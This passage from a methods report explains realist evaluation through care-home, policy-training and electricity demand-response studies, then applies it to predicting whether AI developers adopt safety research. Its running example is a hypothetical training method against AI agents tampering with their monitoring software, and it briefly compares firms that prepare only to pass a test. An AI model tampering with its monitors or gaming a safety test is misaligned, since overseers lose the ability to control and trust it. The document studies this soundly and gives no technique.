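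Eight homes received only the recommendations and a slide presentation on how to apply them. The other 16 received these too, and each nominated a staff member as an internal facilitator, whom outside experts trained and then supported by telephone. Eight facilitators took a 12-month programme ("type A") that required 16 working days and was built on quality improvement, in which they set goals and checked progress against them. The other eight were to take a 24-month programme ("type B") that required 38 days and aimed to change workplace culture. The researchers examined 2,313 residents' records, at the start and every six months for two years, and calculated the percentage of recommended steps that staff had documented.

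| Recommendation | Recommendations only | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen the resident | 28% → 23% | 19% → 36% | 14% → 29% |
| Assess in detail | 38% → 34% | 35% → 45% | 35% → 46% |
| Write a treatment plan | 21% → 49% | 24% → 45% | 27% → 46% |

The figures are average documented compliance at the start and after 24 months. Staff made too few specialist referrals to compare.

Seers and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the three groups. They conclude that all groups improved over time. The improvement is clearest for treatment plans, where homes without a facilitator gained the most. But for screening and assessment, the average fell slightly in homes without a facilitator and rose by 10 to 16 points in the others.

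It would be a mistake to read much into that contrast, because the trial contained far less information than its 2,313 records suggest. Residents of the same home tend to have similar records, since the same staff fill them in. Statisticians measure this similarity with the intra-cluster correlation, ρ, which runs from about 0 (no more alike than residents of different homes) to 1 (identical). When researchers sample *m* residents in each home, the information they obtain is equivalent to

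*m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent residents. The team had planned for 50 residents in each home and a correlation of 0.01, which makes each home worth about 34 independent residents. The correlation at the start turned out to be between 0.40 and 0.55, which makes it worth about two. Allowing for country, time and type of help lowered the correlation to between 0.09 and 0.35, still at least nine times the planned figure.

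The analysis could also have missed a delayed benefit. It compared the groups' averages over the whole study, including the months before facilitators could have had any effect, and the researchers planned to test whether groups improved at different rates only if those averages differed. The confidence intervals rule out the 15-point average advantage that the trial was designed to detect, but they are weaker evidence against a smaller benefit that took a year or more to appear.

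Alongside the trial, many of the same researchers studied what happened in the homes. *A realist process evaluation within the Facilitating Implementation of Research Evidence (FIRE)* (Rycroft-Malone, Seers and colleagues, 2018) draws on 357 interviews with staff, 389 with residents, relatives and other people connected with the homes, and 372 hours of observation. The researchers wrote their first theories before the fieldwork, with help from 30 specialists at a workshop, and ended with four configurations.

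The most important one concerned how much priority a home gave the project. In some homes the trial coincided with a regulator's demand or an existing wish to improve continence care, and the manager and staff stayed in post. Managers there treated the project as a priority and gave the facilitator time and colleagues to work with. Irish managers used forthcoming inspections to keep their staff interested, and Swedish national guidance already required an assessment. In other homes, daily work took priority over the project. One Irish facilitator asked for cover to join the telephone meetings but never got it. The project had money to pay for replacement staff, but homes often could not find any. When the manager who had agreed to take part left, work on the project frequently slowed and sometimes stopped.

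The other configurations either contribute to this one or result from it. Some facilitators found that the training did not fit their needs. Several struggled with telephone meetings in English. One dropped out because the programme taught her nothing new about continence and her home already used the assessments and products. Where managers and staff gave the project priority and support, more people joined in and some changed how they worked. Facilitators who had authority and encouraging managers grew more confident over time.

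The process evaluation shows that few homes had the kind of facilitator the trial was meant to test, so the null result does not necessarily mean that facilitators fail to help people use research. Only six of the 16 homes recruited someone who met the essential criteria and stayed for the whole study. None of the eight type A homes carried out the plan it had made at the start, and only one type B home made significant progress with its own. Interviews also suggest that most homes in the comparison group never used the recommendations they had received, so something else must explain their better treatment plans. Someone at one home told a researcher that staff had checked their records because they knew she was coming. The trial's records alone could not have shown any of this.

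But the process evaluation does not show that the project succeeded despite the null result. Staff described new assessment forms, better monitoring of what residents drank and a more thoughtful attitude to incontinence. Without a similar account from comparable homes, nobody can tell how many of these changes would have happened anyway. Rycroft-Malone and colleagues also do not report whether homes that made the project a priority had better records than homes that did not. That comparison would have tested their main configuration, and the data for it existed, although with so few homes the answer might have been unclear. Their explanation is plausible and matches other research on the role of managers, but it remains a hypothesis for the next trial to test.

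Priority is also an awkward explanation because a manager who releases staff for a project has, almost by definition, made it a priority. Saying that the project advanced because the manager gave it priority comes close to describing the same event twice. The explanation is informative only if the evaluator can identify the conditions behind the decision, such as the inspection timetable or a stable staff, and check them before knowing whether the project succeeded.

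### Firms deciding whether to join a scheme

The firms in Britain's demand-response scheme, introduced earlier, had to consider whether a new practice would be profitable, which ministries, hospitals and care homes rarely have to do. The energy department ran two auctions, in January 2016 and March 2017, and paid the winners to be ready to support the grid when supply was short. The second was open only to firms that could switch off or delay their own use of electricity. Many firms took part through an aggregator, a company that pools the capacity of several clients and takes a share of the payment.

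CAG Consultants' *Evaluation of the Transitional Arrangements* (2017) drew on 64 in-depth interviews, covering every participant in the first auction and a sample of firms that had stayed out, and on a survey of 169 more non-participants. CAG Consultants' *Evaluation of the Transitional Arrangements for Demand Side Response* (2018) drew on interviews with 35 organisations about the second auction. The evaluators wrote a configuration for each organisation, looked for patterns across the cases, and then revised their initial theory. Few of the explanations depended on whether firms understood the scheme.

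Firms that joined usually found that it added income at little extra cost or risk. Most were industrial sites with some slack, such as spare stock or work they could postpone. Many already cut their electricity use at times of peak demand to reduce their network charges, so a few more interruptions made little difference. Other firms joined even though interrupting production was risky for them, because business was poor and they needed the money. The evaluators found the same outcome, participation, in two contexts where firms had different reasons for joining, which a list of participants would not have shown.

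Non-participants also differed. Some ran plants that could not stop without damaging equipment or spoiling the product. Others had small sites, where one year of payments would not cover the cost of new meters. A few had suitable sites and potentially good returns but stayed out because their senior managers doubted the case for taking part. Their energy managers often lacked the time or staff to write a proposal that would reassure the board. Among aggregators, some specialised in faster services that paid better, and others liked the idea but had not yet built the business they needed to take part.

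CAG Consultants' *Evaluation of the Transitional Arrangements* (2019) covers the final stage and examines what the payments changed. The second auction led to 293 megawatts of capacity from firms willing to cut their own demand, against an estimated 60 to 90 megawatts in the first. Part of the rise came from the rules, since the first auction also accepted generators, and the second auction's price was higher, at £45 per kilowatt instead of £27.50. Newcomers used the scheme as a low-risk way to learn, in line with the configuration described earlier, and some invested in equipment that would make it cheaper to take part again. For experienced firms the high price was mainly a windfall, because they would have offered the same capacity without it. All the participants entered the main electricity auctions in 2018, but prices there were lower, so not all their capacity won a contract.

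To qualify, a firm had to show that it could reduce its demand for 30 minutes. The evaluation found that some participants put together groups of sites that would pass this test, paying less attention to whether the sites could respond to a real emergency, which might last longer. No emergency occurred that year, so nobody found out whether they could. An AI developer can similarly prepare just to pass a safety test, and an evaluator who records only that it passed may wrongly conclude that the developer used the underlying research result.

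The final stage used process tracing, in which the evaluator works out what evidence to expect if each competing explanation of a single case were true. According to *Transitional Arrangements evaluation appendices*, interviewers also put their theories to the firms and asked whether they agreed. This can bring out details that an open question would miss, but people may agree with a plausible account that had little to do with their decision.

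Firms also had reasons to slant their answers, because the government was consulting on the future of the market during the first stage and participants stood to gain from higher prices and easier rules. To guard against lobbying, the evaluators checked interviews against auction records and other sources. They had less evidence about firms that stayed out. The screening survey for the second auction had a response rate of only 22 per cent, and the team interviewed eight firms that might have been expected to join but did not, along with some aggregators. They warn that they could not test their account of non-participation across such a large and varied group. According to BEIS's *Evaluation of the transitional arrangements for demand-side response* (2022), the department used the findings in its five-year review of the Energy Act 2013.

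### What recurs, and how an AI developer differs

The most common explanation across these settings is that someone with authority has to release time or money. Care home managers, senior civil servants and company boards had this power, and when they did not use it, the enthusiasm of a facilitator, a trainee or an energy manager seldom made up for it. People were also more willing to use something that helped them meet a demand they already faced. Continence guidelines advanced where inspectors were coming, hospital projects where income depended on the result, and demand response where firms were already avoiding peak charges.

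A trusted go-between helped in three of the settings. BCURE's accompanying partners, the CLAHRCs' boundary spanners and the electricity aggregators all did work that users could not easily do themselves. This explanation has limits, because FIRE facilitators without time or authority achieved little. Practical experience also helped in several settings. Officials and clinicians were more likely to use tools they had helped to make, and newcomers to the electricity market learned by taking part on easy terms.

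The agreement between the studies is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because Rycroft-Malone and several of her colleagues worked on both the CLAHRC study and FIRE, and researchers who share a theory tend to notice the same things. The demand-response evaluation is more independent, so its finding about boards and busy energy managers deserves more weight.

At an AI developer, the same mechanisms may work through different people. Large developers employ their own safety researchers, so the boundary that matters may be between the safety team and the people who train or sell the models, and the go-between may be a colleague instead of a visitor. If the developer's own staff produced the result, they don't need persuading that it is true, so the evaluator has to ask who else in the company needed persuading.

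Outside demand for AI safety research is weaker, or was until recently. Inspectors ask about few safety results, and no government auction pays developers to adopt them. A care home that follows continence advice also helps its own residents, whereas much of the gain from a safer AI model may go to people who never use it, while the company bears the cost. Unless customers or regulators want a safety practice, the company may gain little by adopting it.

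The CLAHRCs faced competition only when their grants came up for renewal, but AI developers face it constantly. Competition made even Oakdown guarded, although it was a publicly funded partnership that existed to spread good practice, and a private company has less reason to be open.

How long a finding stays valid also matters. The advice on incontinence was still sound at the end of the FIRE trial, so a home that ignored it for two years missed useful guidance. An AI safety result may concern a kind of model that developers replace within months, and a team that ignores it may have judged correctly that it would not apply to the next one.

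Governments or public research bodies paid for all four evaluations and could help the evaluators get access. The evaluators interviewed managers and staff, often more than once, and the energy team could check what firms told them against official auction records. Outsiders who study an AI developer seldom get such interviews or have official records to check them against.

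## Writing context-mechanism-outcome configurations for a safety result

Evaluators learned in care homes and ministries that research goes unused unless a manager frees up time for it. That lesson does not predict what a particular AI developer will do with a particular result. To predict that, the evaluator has to write a configuration that names a condition, a line of reasoning and an outcome.

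Suppose a university team publishes a training method that makes AI agents less likely to tamper with the software that monitors them. The team releases its code and its measurements on a small, freely available model. It also reports that training takes longer and that the agents refuse legitimate tasks slightly more often. One developer uses the method in its next model and another does not.

### From resources to a sentence

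In *Introduction to Realist Evaluation*, a talk for newcomers, Punton (2024) uses the breakfast club as her example. She first lists what the club offers, then asks how different children might respond to each item and what might affect their response. She labels the parts as context, mechanism and outcome only after this, and then joins them in a sentence.

An evaluator can treat the university team's paper in the same way. It offers code, measurements and evidence that agents do tamper with monitoring. The evaluator should also list the longer training and the extra refusals, because drawbacks affect how people respond to an offer.

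The next step is to ask who has to decide, and "the company" is too vague an answer. The head of training has to find computing time, a product manager has to accept the refusals, and a lawyer may have to approve any public promise. Some realist researchers give the actor a separate place in the configuration. *What's in a Realist Configuration?*, by De Weger, Van Vooren and colleagues, discusses this variation.

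The evaluator then works out how each person might reason. TASO passes on the suggestion of imagining that reasoning, and Pawson and Tilley ask newcomers to spend 10 to 15 minutes filling a grid with possible mechanisms, contexts and outcomes. The product manager in the example might see the extra refusals as a source of complaints, as a sign of reliability or as too rare to matter, but these are guesses that still need to be checked.

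One way to find the relevant conditions is to ask what would have to change for the same person to decide the other way. A manager who expects complaints might welcome the refusals if most customers were banks. Roger Gomm's checklist, which Pawson and Tilley adapted, can suggest further conditions. It compares an organisation where a practice succeeded with one that is considering it, on factors that include staff time and money, the experience and commitment of key people, the organisation's structure and culture, and the political and legal environment.

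Finally, the evaluator chooses a step on the uptake scale, sets a date and writes everything as one sentence:

*If most of a developer's customers are businesses that would rather have an agent stop than exceed its instructions, the product manager will regard the extra refusals as a selling point, and the developer will use the method in its next major model.*

The other developer needs a sentence too. If most of its users are individuals who want quick answers, its product manager will expect complaints, and the method will get no further than "tested".

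### The "eye opener" and its extra column

The BCURE evaluators found these configurations hard to write. In *Reflections from a Realist Evaluation in Progress*, Punton, Vogel and Lloyd (2016) recall repeatedly asking whether something was a mechanism, part of the context or part of the programme. Their first configurations "unravelled many times". They added a column for the intervention, to separate what project staff controlled, such as the length of a course, from what they did not, such as trainees' professional incentives to attend. Their "eye opener" example has an entry in each of the four columns, and the monitoring method can be set out the same way.

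| | Intervention | Context | Mechanism | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCURE's "eye opener" | Training is practical, interactive and tailored to need, and reaches people who can apply it directly | Trainees have outside pressure or incentives to apply it, and already want to use evidence | Trainees see that the training applies to their own work and put it into practice | Trainees immediately start to apply the principles in their work |
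| The monitoring method | Researchers release working code and measurements | Most customers are businesses that want cautious agents | The product manager regards extra refusals as a selling point | The developer uses the method in its next major model |

The extra column is useful to safety researchers because it lists what they can change. They cannot choose a developer's customers, but they can release better code or repeat their measurements on a larger model.

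The BCURE team wrote each configuration as a sentence that people could understand without knowing the realist terms, and gave each one a catchy name. Both habits helped team members talk to each other and to officials. The *Supplementary Guide* repeats both tips, though it acknowledges that the "eye opener" sentence is rather long.

Small changes in wording also change what the "eye opener" predicts. In the version above, trainees need both outside pressure or incentives and their own motivation. In another version in the same paper, either is enough. An official who wants to use evidence but whose managers are indifferent would change her habits only according to the second version. The mechanism also overlaps with the outcome, since putting the training into practice is much the same as applying its principles at work. If the mechanism ended when trainees saw the point of the training,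 an evaluator could find people who saw the point but changed nothing, and ask what stopped them.

Punton and colleagues borrow the idea of a ladder of abstraction to find the middle range. The bottom rung is a single trainee's remark that the course helped with a current task. The top rung is the advice to give the right resources to the right people in the right circumstances, which is always true but too general to be useful. The "eye opener" belongs in between. For the monitoring method, "companies adopt what suits them" is too abstract, and "a bank praised the refusals in March" is too specific.

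### Telling a context from a mechanism

Sources disagree even about the standard example. Pawson and Tilley compared a programme to a spark that lands on gunpowder. As Dalkin and colleagues recount it, the mechanism is the chemical composition of the powder, the outcome is the explosion, and the context includes whether the powder is dry, compact and supplied with oxygen. The *Supplementary Guide* instead treats the spark as the mechanism, calls the chemistry an "inner potential" and leaves it out of the formula.

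If we label the spark as the mechanism, the university team's paper is a mechanism too. Both developers received the same paper, so the mechanism would be the same at both, and the explanation would leave out how anyone responded to the paper. This label also conflicts with the guide's own definition of a mechanism, which includes people's response.

Splitting the mechanism into a resource and people's reasoning, as Dalkin and colleagues do, resolves most of the conflict. The spark is the resource, the powder's reaction corresponds to the reasoning, and dryness is part of the context. The analogy is still imperfect because the powder has its chemistry before the spark arrives, whereas a manager forms an opinion of a paper only after hearing about it.

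A working test follows from this. The evaluator first fixes one decision and its date, and then asks three questions about each item:

1. Would it have been true of the developer if nobody had published the result? If so, it is context.
2. Did it arrive with the result? Then it is a resource.
3. Did somebody come to think or feel it because of the result? Then it is reasoning.

A developer's customers and spare computing power are context, the code is a resource, the product manager's worry about complaints is reasoning, and the developer's next action is the outcome.

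Some items can fit more than one category. *Understanding 'context' in realist evaluation and synthesis* (Greenhalgh and Manzano, 2021) cites a study of research partnerships in which trust was sometimes a condition for working together and sometimes a response to it. Checking when the item arose settles most such cases. Engineers' trust in a university team is context if they had it before the team published, and reasoning if they developed it because the code worked.

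Shaw, Steele Gray and colleagues (2018) conclude in *Mechanisms, contexts and points of contention* that the distinction between mechanism and context may ultimately be arbitrary. In their research on integrated primary care in Canada and New Zealand, mechanisms early in a causal chain became context once the team looked at later links. The evaluator therefore has to specify which decision is being explained before labelling anything as mechanism or context. When a developer is deciding whether to try the monitoring method, the engineers' curiosity about it is reasoning, which is part of the mechanism. Six months later, when the developer is deciding whether to use the method in a new model, the engineers' enthusiasm already exists, so it is context.

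### Repairing a weak statement

Greenhalgh and Manzano examined 40 realist studies and protocols from 2018 and found that only 18 defined context. Some listed contexts and mechanisms without connecting them, which is also a risk with Pawson and Tilley's grid. Others connected them in a formulaic way. For example, a study of pressure injuries in a Singapore hospital attributed better coordination of care to "communication agents" and a culture of teamwork, which gave staff more chances for supportive communication. Greenhalgh and Manzano object that this does not explain what about the agents or the teamwork has this effect.

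"A strong safety culture leads to adoption" has the same fault. It may also be circular, since outsiders often judge a company's safety culture by the practices it has adopted. The first repair is to replace "culture" with something that an evaluator could check before the paper came out. Staff might worry about risk, or senior people might praise caution, or a team might once have delayed a release for safety reasons without suffering for it. The last of these gives:

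*Developers whose managers have accepted a delay for safety reasons adopt more safety results.*

An evaluator can now look for the condition, but the sentence still contains no person and no reasoning. Greenhalgh and Manzano praise a study of South African clubs for patients taking HIV medication because it supplies both. Patients who have a healthy relationship with the person running the club trust that person and feel supported, so they stay in care and keep taking their medication. The equivalent for the monitoring method is:

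*If managers have accepted such a delay, the head of training will not expect blame for missing a deadline, and will judge the method on whether it works.*

It remains to add the outcome and the contrasting case:

*The developer will then use the method in its next major model. If managers have blamed staff for such a delay, the head of training will protect the deadline, and the method will stop at "tested".*

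This version could be shown wrong if a developer with a record of tolerating delays shelved the method anyway, or if one with a record of punishing them used it. Unlike the original statement, it also predicts that the developer's record on delays should stop making a difference if the university team finds a way to avoid the longer training, because there would then be no deadline to protect.

### Eight candidate configurations

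The reasons a developer might use or ignore a safety result fall under eight headings, each with a nickname, as in BCURE.

The "price tag" concerns cost to the product. Alignment means making an AI system do what people intend. *Alignment Tax*, an entry on LessWrong, an online forum about AI and reasoning, defines the alignment tax as the extra cost of an aligned system compared with an unaligned one. This includes money, developers' time, computing power and lost performance, which can range from no loss to a total loss. In this configuration, if the monitoring method noticeably weakens a developer's product, product managers will expect to lose more than they gain, and the method will stop at "tested".

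The tax depends partly on context, because the same technique can impose a larger tax on one developer than on another. *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024), a post on the same forum, quotes Anthropic researchers who found that training for helpfulness and harmlessness improved large models but reduced the abilities of small ones. The post's main example of a technique whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. The leading developers all use it, probably because they could not compete without it. One reader objected that teaching a model to refuse requests still imposes a tax, even if the rest of the technique improves the product. An evaluator should therefore check which part of the technique a developer uses before counting its use as uptake of safety research.

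A developer may also be unable to judge a result. The business scholars Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued in 1990 that a firm's absorptive capacity, its ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and apply it, depends largely on what the firm already knows. In the "test bench" configuration, a developer whose staff have worked on related problems can try the method on its own models, and the method soon reaches "tested". Where staff lack that experience, they cannot tell whether measurements on a small model apply to theirs, and the method stays at "known". Wealth alone would not help, because a rich company may have nobody who has studied how agents evade monitoring.

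In the "not invented here" explanation, staff could test the method but don't. If outside results have disappointed them before, they will assume that this method won't work on their models, and it will stay at "known". BCURE's officials were more likely to use tools they had helped to make, so a joint project between the university team and the developer's engineers might overcome the distrust. If staff test the method and reject it because it fails, a different explanation applies.

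The "inside advocate" is a senior person who believes in the method and can direct staff or provide money. BCURE's evaluators first described such people as "transformational leaders", with seniority, commitment, credibility and good political relationships. If a developer has one, the head of training will expect support for the extra work, and the developer will use the method. A junior enthusiast can show colleagues how the method works but cannot approve the computing time. However, Punton and Vogel's *Keeping it real* reports that in the second year the evaluators found the programme had created some of the advocates, because officials became enthusiastic after seeing a useful tool. An evaluator therefore has to check whether the advocate supported the method before the developer decided to use it.

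Fear of losing users, the "exit door", resembles the "price tag" but depends on what users notice. A method may lower a test score without users noticing, or irritate them without making the model less capable. The configuration is that if users notice extra refusals and can easily switch to another product, managers will expect them to leave and will keep the method out of the main release.

BCURE's "reinforcement" is a starting point for legal duty, since its evaluators proposed that incentives work better with legislation behind them. But "the law requires it" does not explain how anyone reasons. Greenhalgh and Manzano make this criticism of a review of HIV testing that treated laws against homosexuality, and rules on reporting positive tests, simply as barriers. In the "legal file" configuration, if a regulator can check for the monitoring method and fine a developer that lacks it, the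 company's lawyers will treat its absence as a liability, and the developer will use the method by the legal deadline. If the regulator checks only documents, "adopted on paper" may satisfy the lawyers.

Reputation, or the "shop window", needs more conditions to work than people usually suppose. Pawson and Tilley summarise a review by Pawson of five schemes that publicised bad performance, including lists of people who had not paid a local tax and ratings of American hospitals. The most successful was the British government's Car Theft Index. Ford made six of the seven ranges of car that the 1992 index rated as high risk, and quickly improved their security. Pawson attributes this to five conditions coming together: Ford had a reputation to protect, bad publicity could reduce its sales, the press was interested, buyers could easily choose another make, and the Home Office had authority as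 a watchdog. The equivalent configuration for an AI safety result is that if a body that customers respect publishes a comparison they can act on, and the press covers it, executives will fear for the company's name and sales, and the developer will use the method in its next model. One critical report that few customers read should have little effect.

In the "convoy" configuration, a developer waits for its competitors. If rivals already use the method, managers will no longer expect their company to be the only one with slower training and more refusals, and will use it too. But if users dislike the refusals and can switch, managers may instead leave the method out, hoping to attract the rivals' customers. The evaluator has to specify which of these conditions hold before predicting what the developer will do.

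| Configuration | Expected if true | Expected if false |
|---|---|---|
| Price tag | Developers take up the method when somebody makes it cheaper | A developer ignores a version that costs nothing, or accepts a large loss of performance |
| Test bench | Developers with related experience run trials first, and others begin after hiring such staff | Developers without that experience run trials just as early |
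| Not invented here | Staff use a similar in-house method, or accept the outside one after a joint project | Outside and in-house methods of equal quality fare equally well |
| Inside advocate | A senior person backed the method before the decision, and work slows if that person leaves | Senior support appears only afterwards, or a powerful advocate achieves nothing |
| Exit door | The method appears first in products whose users cannot easily leave or will not notice | The developer omits it even where customers have asked for it |
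| Legal file | Use starts near the deadline and covers only the models that the law covers | Use began before anyone proposed the law, or extends well beyond it |
| Shop window | Use follows a widely reported comparison, and developers with more sales at risk move sooner | Exposed developers ignore the comparison, or the developer had already adopted the method quietly |
| Convoy | Use follows a rival's announcement and ends if rivals drop the method | The developer moves first, or continues after rivals stop |

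Several of these configurations may operate at one company, and one may lead to another. Punton and colleagues link configurations by treating the outcome of one as the context of the next. For example, an inside advocate might obtain a trial of the monitoring method. If the trial found few extra refusals, a product manager who had objected to the method for that reason might then drop the objection.

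Eight configurations are still a lot to investigate. BCURE's evaluators began with 19 from their reading, tested 14 in the second year and finished with five. They chose which to keep partly by what the funder wanted to know. From the start they left out any account of how training gives people skills, because they could not study the psychology of learning. For the monitoring method, an evaluator could drop the legal file at once if no law requires anything like it.

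## Choosing comparisons and gathering evidence

Even without the legal file, an evaluator has seven explanations for why one developer used the monitoring method and another did not, and most fit that fact equally well. To tell them apart, the evaluator needs cases in which they predict different outcomes, and then people or documents that can show how the developer decided.

### Three comparisons

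At this stage Pawson and Tilley mainly compare subgroups to see whether a theory explains who gained from a programme and who did not. To study the uptake of safety research, an evaluator can compare two developers, two results at one developer, or one developer at two dates.

Comparing two developers that read the same paper holds the resource constant, but almost everything else differs. Suppose the developer that used the monitoring method sells mainly to businesses, while the other sells mainly to individuals who can easily switch. That difference fits the exit door explanation. But if the first developer also has a senior enthusiast and more staff experienced in monitoring, the inside advocate and test bench explanations fit too. Ideally the evaluator would find two developers that differ only in their customers, but such pairs are rare. If each of seven conditions can be present or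 absent, there are 2⁷ = 128 possible combinations, and the Future of Life Institute's index covers only nine companies.

Comparing two results at one developer holds the organisation constant, including its customers, senior managers and wealth. If the developer uses one result and shelves the other, a general trait such as a "strong safety culture" cannot fully explain the difference. Suppose it ignores a university team's method but uses an in-house method that costs as much and works as well. A bias against outside work could explain that choice, but cost could not. However, two results seldom differ in only one respect. Different people may also have decided on each, or the first may have used up the computing time that the second needed.

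An evaluator can also compare how one developer uses the same research result in two products. If a monitoring method is in the version for banks but not in the consumer app, the evaluator can rule out any explanation that applies equally to both, such as a lack of staff able to test it.

Comparing one developer before and after a change holds constant the research result and much about the company. The change might be a new head of training, a rival's announcement or a new law. If a developer shelves a method for a year and adopts it weeks after a rival does, the convoy explanation becomes more plausible. But the university team may also have released better code that year, or the developer may have started selling a kind of agent that needs the method more. A second developer that did not go through the change helps to check the explanation. If only one of them hired a new head of training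 in March and both adopted the method in April, the new head is probably not the reason.

The evaluator also has to decide when the "before" period ended. A developer's lawyers may have started preparing for California's SB 53 while legislators were still debating it. An evaluator who counts everything until the law came into force as "before" could then miss its effect.

### Property marking as a model

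Gloria Laycock's property-marking trial in South Wales is a good model because she listed the rival mechanisms before choosing where to test them. The *Supplementary Guide* describes how she started with four and looked for evidence for and against each.

The four mechanisms should produce different evidence. If marking made stolen goods harder to sell, buyers would turn them down. If it helped the police to prove theft, convictions would rise, and if it helped them to trace owners, more goods would be returned. Only deterrence could reduce burglary before the police had caught anyone or recovered any goods. A fall in burglary with little change in convictions or returned goods would therefore suggest deterrence, the mechanism that Laycock's evidence tended to support.

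She also chose a setting where any effect would show. The publicity and house visits meant that burglars and residents knew about the scheme, and the villages' isolation made it harder for burglars to move to the next street. An evaluator studying developers can look for similar conditions by choosing a widely discussed result, so that ignorance can't explain why a developer doesn't use it. It also helps if the result has few substitutes, because a developer that drops it then can't quietly replace it with something similar.

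A favourable setting can show that a mechanism works there, but gives little idea of how often it works elsewhere. It can also combine several causes. Laycock's villagers received the whole package at once, including the marking and the window stickers, so her suggestion that the stickers were the deterrent remained a conjecture. Testing it would require handing out stickers without the marking.

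### Interviewing to test a theory

Documents rarely record why a manager turned down a method, so the evaluator has to ask. In a realist interview, the interviewer explains a theory and asks the respondent to correct it, which Pawson calls a teacher-learner cycle. Textbooks usually advise interviewers to stay neutral and hide what they know. Manzano (2016), in *The Craft of Interviewing in Realist Evaluation*, quotes a manual that recommends playing the "amiable incompetent", someone friendly and intelligent who has to be told things. That approach suits a researcher who wants people's experiences in their own words.

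Manzano studied a policy meant to get patients out of hospital sooner. She told a discharge nurse one theory, that the policy sent people to care homes too early, and asked whether a particular patient could have gone home instead. The nurse thought he could have managed with several care visits a day, but he had been in hospital for a long time, was afraid of being alone and had medical problems that needed monitoring. The answer supported part of the theory and added a reason it had left out, that some patients feel safer in a care home.

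Interview questions change as the theory develops. Manzano begins with practitioners who know a programme well and asks broadly where and for whom it works. Later she asks people to explain differences, such as why a problem that arose in London did not arise locally. Two product managers interviewed a month apart might therefore be asked different questions, which would be a fault in a standardised survey.

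People may agree with whatever the interviewer suggests, as the firms in the demand-response evaluation may have done. *A roadmap to realist interviews in health professions education research*, by Rees, Davis and colleagues, reproduces an exchange in which the interviewer suggested that a mixture of teaching methods had made a trainee reflect, and the trainee simply said yes. The trainee gave an explanation only when asked how the workshop had helped, saying that discussing the material with others made it easier to remember. Rees and colleagues pass on the advice that interviewers should mention cases where a programme failed as well as cases where it worked. Other researchers let people tell their story before they hear the theory, reversing the usual order.

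The questions below combine these precautions, using the monitoring method as the example.

| Respondent | Opening question | Theory to correct | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher | When did you first hear about the method, and what did you do next? | I suspect your team tested it quickly because some of you had worked on monitoring before. What have I got wrong? | Which outside methods have you tested without that kind of experience? |
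| Product manager | Can you tell me about the last safety change that your users noticed? | One idea is that the extra refusals kept this method out of the app because users could switch. Did something else matter more? | Your business customers can't switch so easily. Why did you make the same decision for them? |
| Executive | Who had to approve the extra training time, and who else wanted it? | At another company, the method went in only after a competitor announced it. How was your decision different? | When have you kept a safeguard that a competitor dropped? |

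The evaluator asks each person about what they are likely to know. A researcher can describe the tests but may be guessing about the board's reasons, and an executive may never have heard that engineers distrusted the code. Manzano notes that people often explain themselves in more detail if they know the interviewer is also talking to colleagues who disagree. At a small company, the evaluator has to let them know this without revealing who said what.

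Realist evaluation has no fixed number of interviews. Manzano considers the common rule of 20 to 30 unreliable for realist work, because evaluators confirm or abandon a theory by checking it against several kinds of evidence, not by interviewing until they hear nothing new. A few people can also supply a lot of evidence, since each has been through many events that bear on the theory. Her hospital study followed only 14 patients but included 39 interviews, 73 observations and 93 other activities, such as phone calls and informal conversations. Similarly, a study of frontier developers might have only two companies to compare, but it could examine dozens of decisions about safety research at each.

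### How realist evaluators collect evidence in practice

Published evaluations often fall short of this advice. For *Methods in realist evaluation*, Renmans and Castellano Pleguezuelo (2022) searched five databases in February 2021 and analysed 166 evaluations. Of these, 97 per cent used interviews, 55 per cent used observation (which here includes reading documents and records) and 26 per cent used surveys. Only 8 per cent used less common methods, such as diaries or photographs. About a third relied on a single method, nearly always interviews.

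Of the 155 studies with individual interviews, only 28 used the realist technique of openly testing a theory, and most of the others used ordinary semi-structured or in-depth interviews. About half of the studies with interviews interviewed only the people who ran or oversaw the programme or only the people who used it.

Sampling was based on theory even less often. In 111 studies, evaluators deliberately picked their respondents, usually for their roles or to get a range of views. Evaluators in only six of these studies gave a theoretical reason, meaning that they chose people who were well placed to test a particular claim.

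The figures are limited because three of the five databases specialise in medicine or health, the review left out unpublished evaluations, and it relied on what the studies reported about their methods. Rees and colleagues found similar gaps in a smaller set of 12 studies of training for health professionals. Half of these studies used interviews alone, and only three printed their questions.

An evaluator of AI developers should choose interviewees according to the theory being tested, because choosing them by role could mislead. The head of safety at each company, for example, probably supported the monitoring method and may not know why the product team refused it. To test the theory that managers reject the method because they fear losing users, the evaluator should look for a product whose users cannot easily leave and whose manager rejected the method anyway. That manager's reasons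 could show that the theory is wrong.

### Sources on developers and their biases

Most of what outsiders can learn about an AI developer comes from people with a stake in its reputation, and each kind of source tends to mislead in a different way.

| Source | What it can help to establish | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
| System card | That staff ran a test on a named model by a certain date | The developer chooses what to report, and may leave out methods that failed or that it wants to keep secret |
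| Safety framework | What the developer has promised, and when the wording changed | Staff write it for regulators, customers and critics, and it describes intentions |
| Outside scorecard | How developers compare on the same questions | Graders reward disclosure, choose the criteria and often depend on companies' own answers |
| Leaked document | What staff told each other when they did not expect outsiders to read it | The leaker chooses it, and it may be a draft or one side of an argument |
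| Testimony of former staff | How people reasoned and who had the final word | People who leave in protest differ from those who stay, and they know their own team best |
| Company reply | Which allegations the company denies, and which it doesn't address | Press officers and lawyers word it to protect the company, often in general terms |

A biased source can still be good evidence, especially for claims that go against its author's interest. A system card that reports a failed safeguard is more convincing than one that reports a success, because the developer had a reason to leave the failure out. If a former employee with a grievance says that managers delayed a launch for safety reasons, the evaluator has good reason to believe it.

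Showing that a developer did not use a method takes more care than showing that it did, because developers do not disclose all their safety work. If a system card does not mention the monitoring method, that is evidence of non-use only if the developer normally lists its training methods in that much detail.

Sources may also depend on each other. A developer can describe a practice in its system card, repeat the description in a survey and get a higher scorecard grade because of it. A journalist may then cite the grade. The system card, survey, scorecard and article would all rest on the developer's word. For each claim, the evaluator should find out who first made it and how that person knew.

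The sources also provide better evidence of when a developer made a decision than of why. A system card can show that a developer tested the monitoring method, which is enough to place the developer on the uptake scale, but it will rarely show that a product manager feared losing users. Evidence about reasoning has to come mainly from internal documents and people who were there, so the explanation will usually be less certain than the outcome.

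### Conflicting accounts of OpenAI

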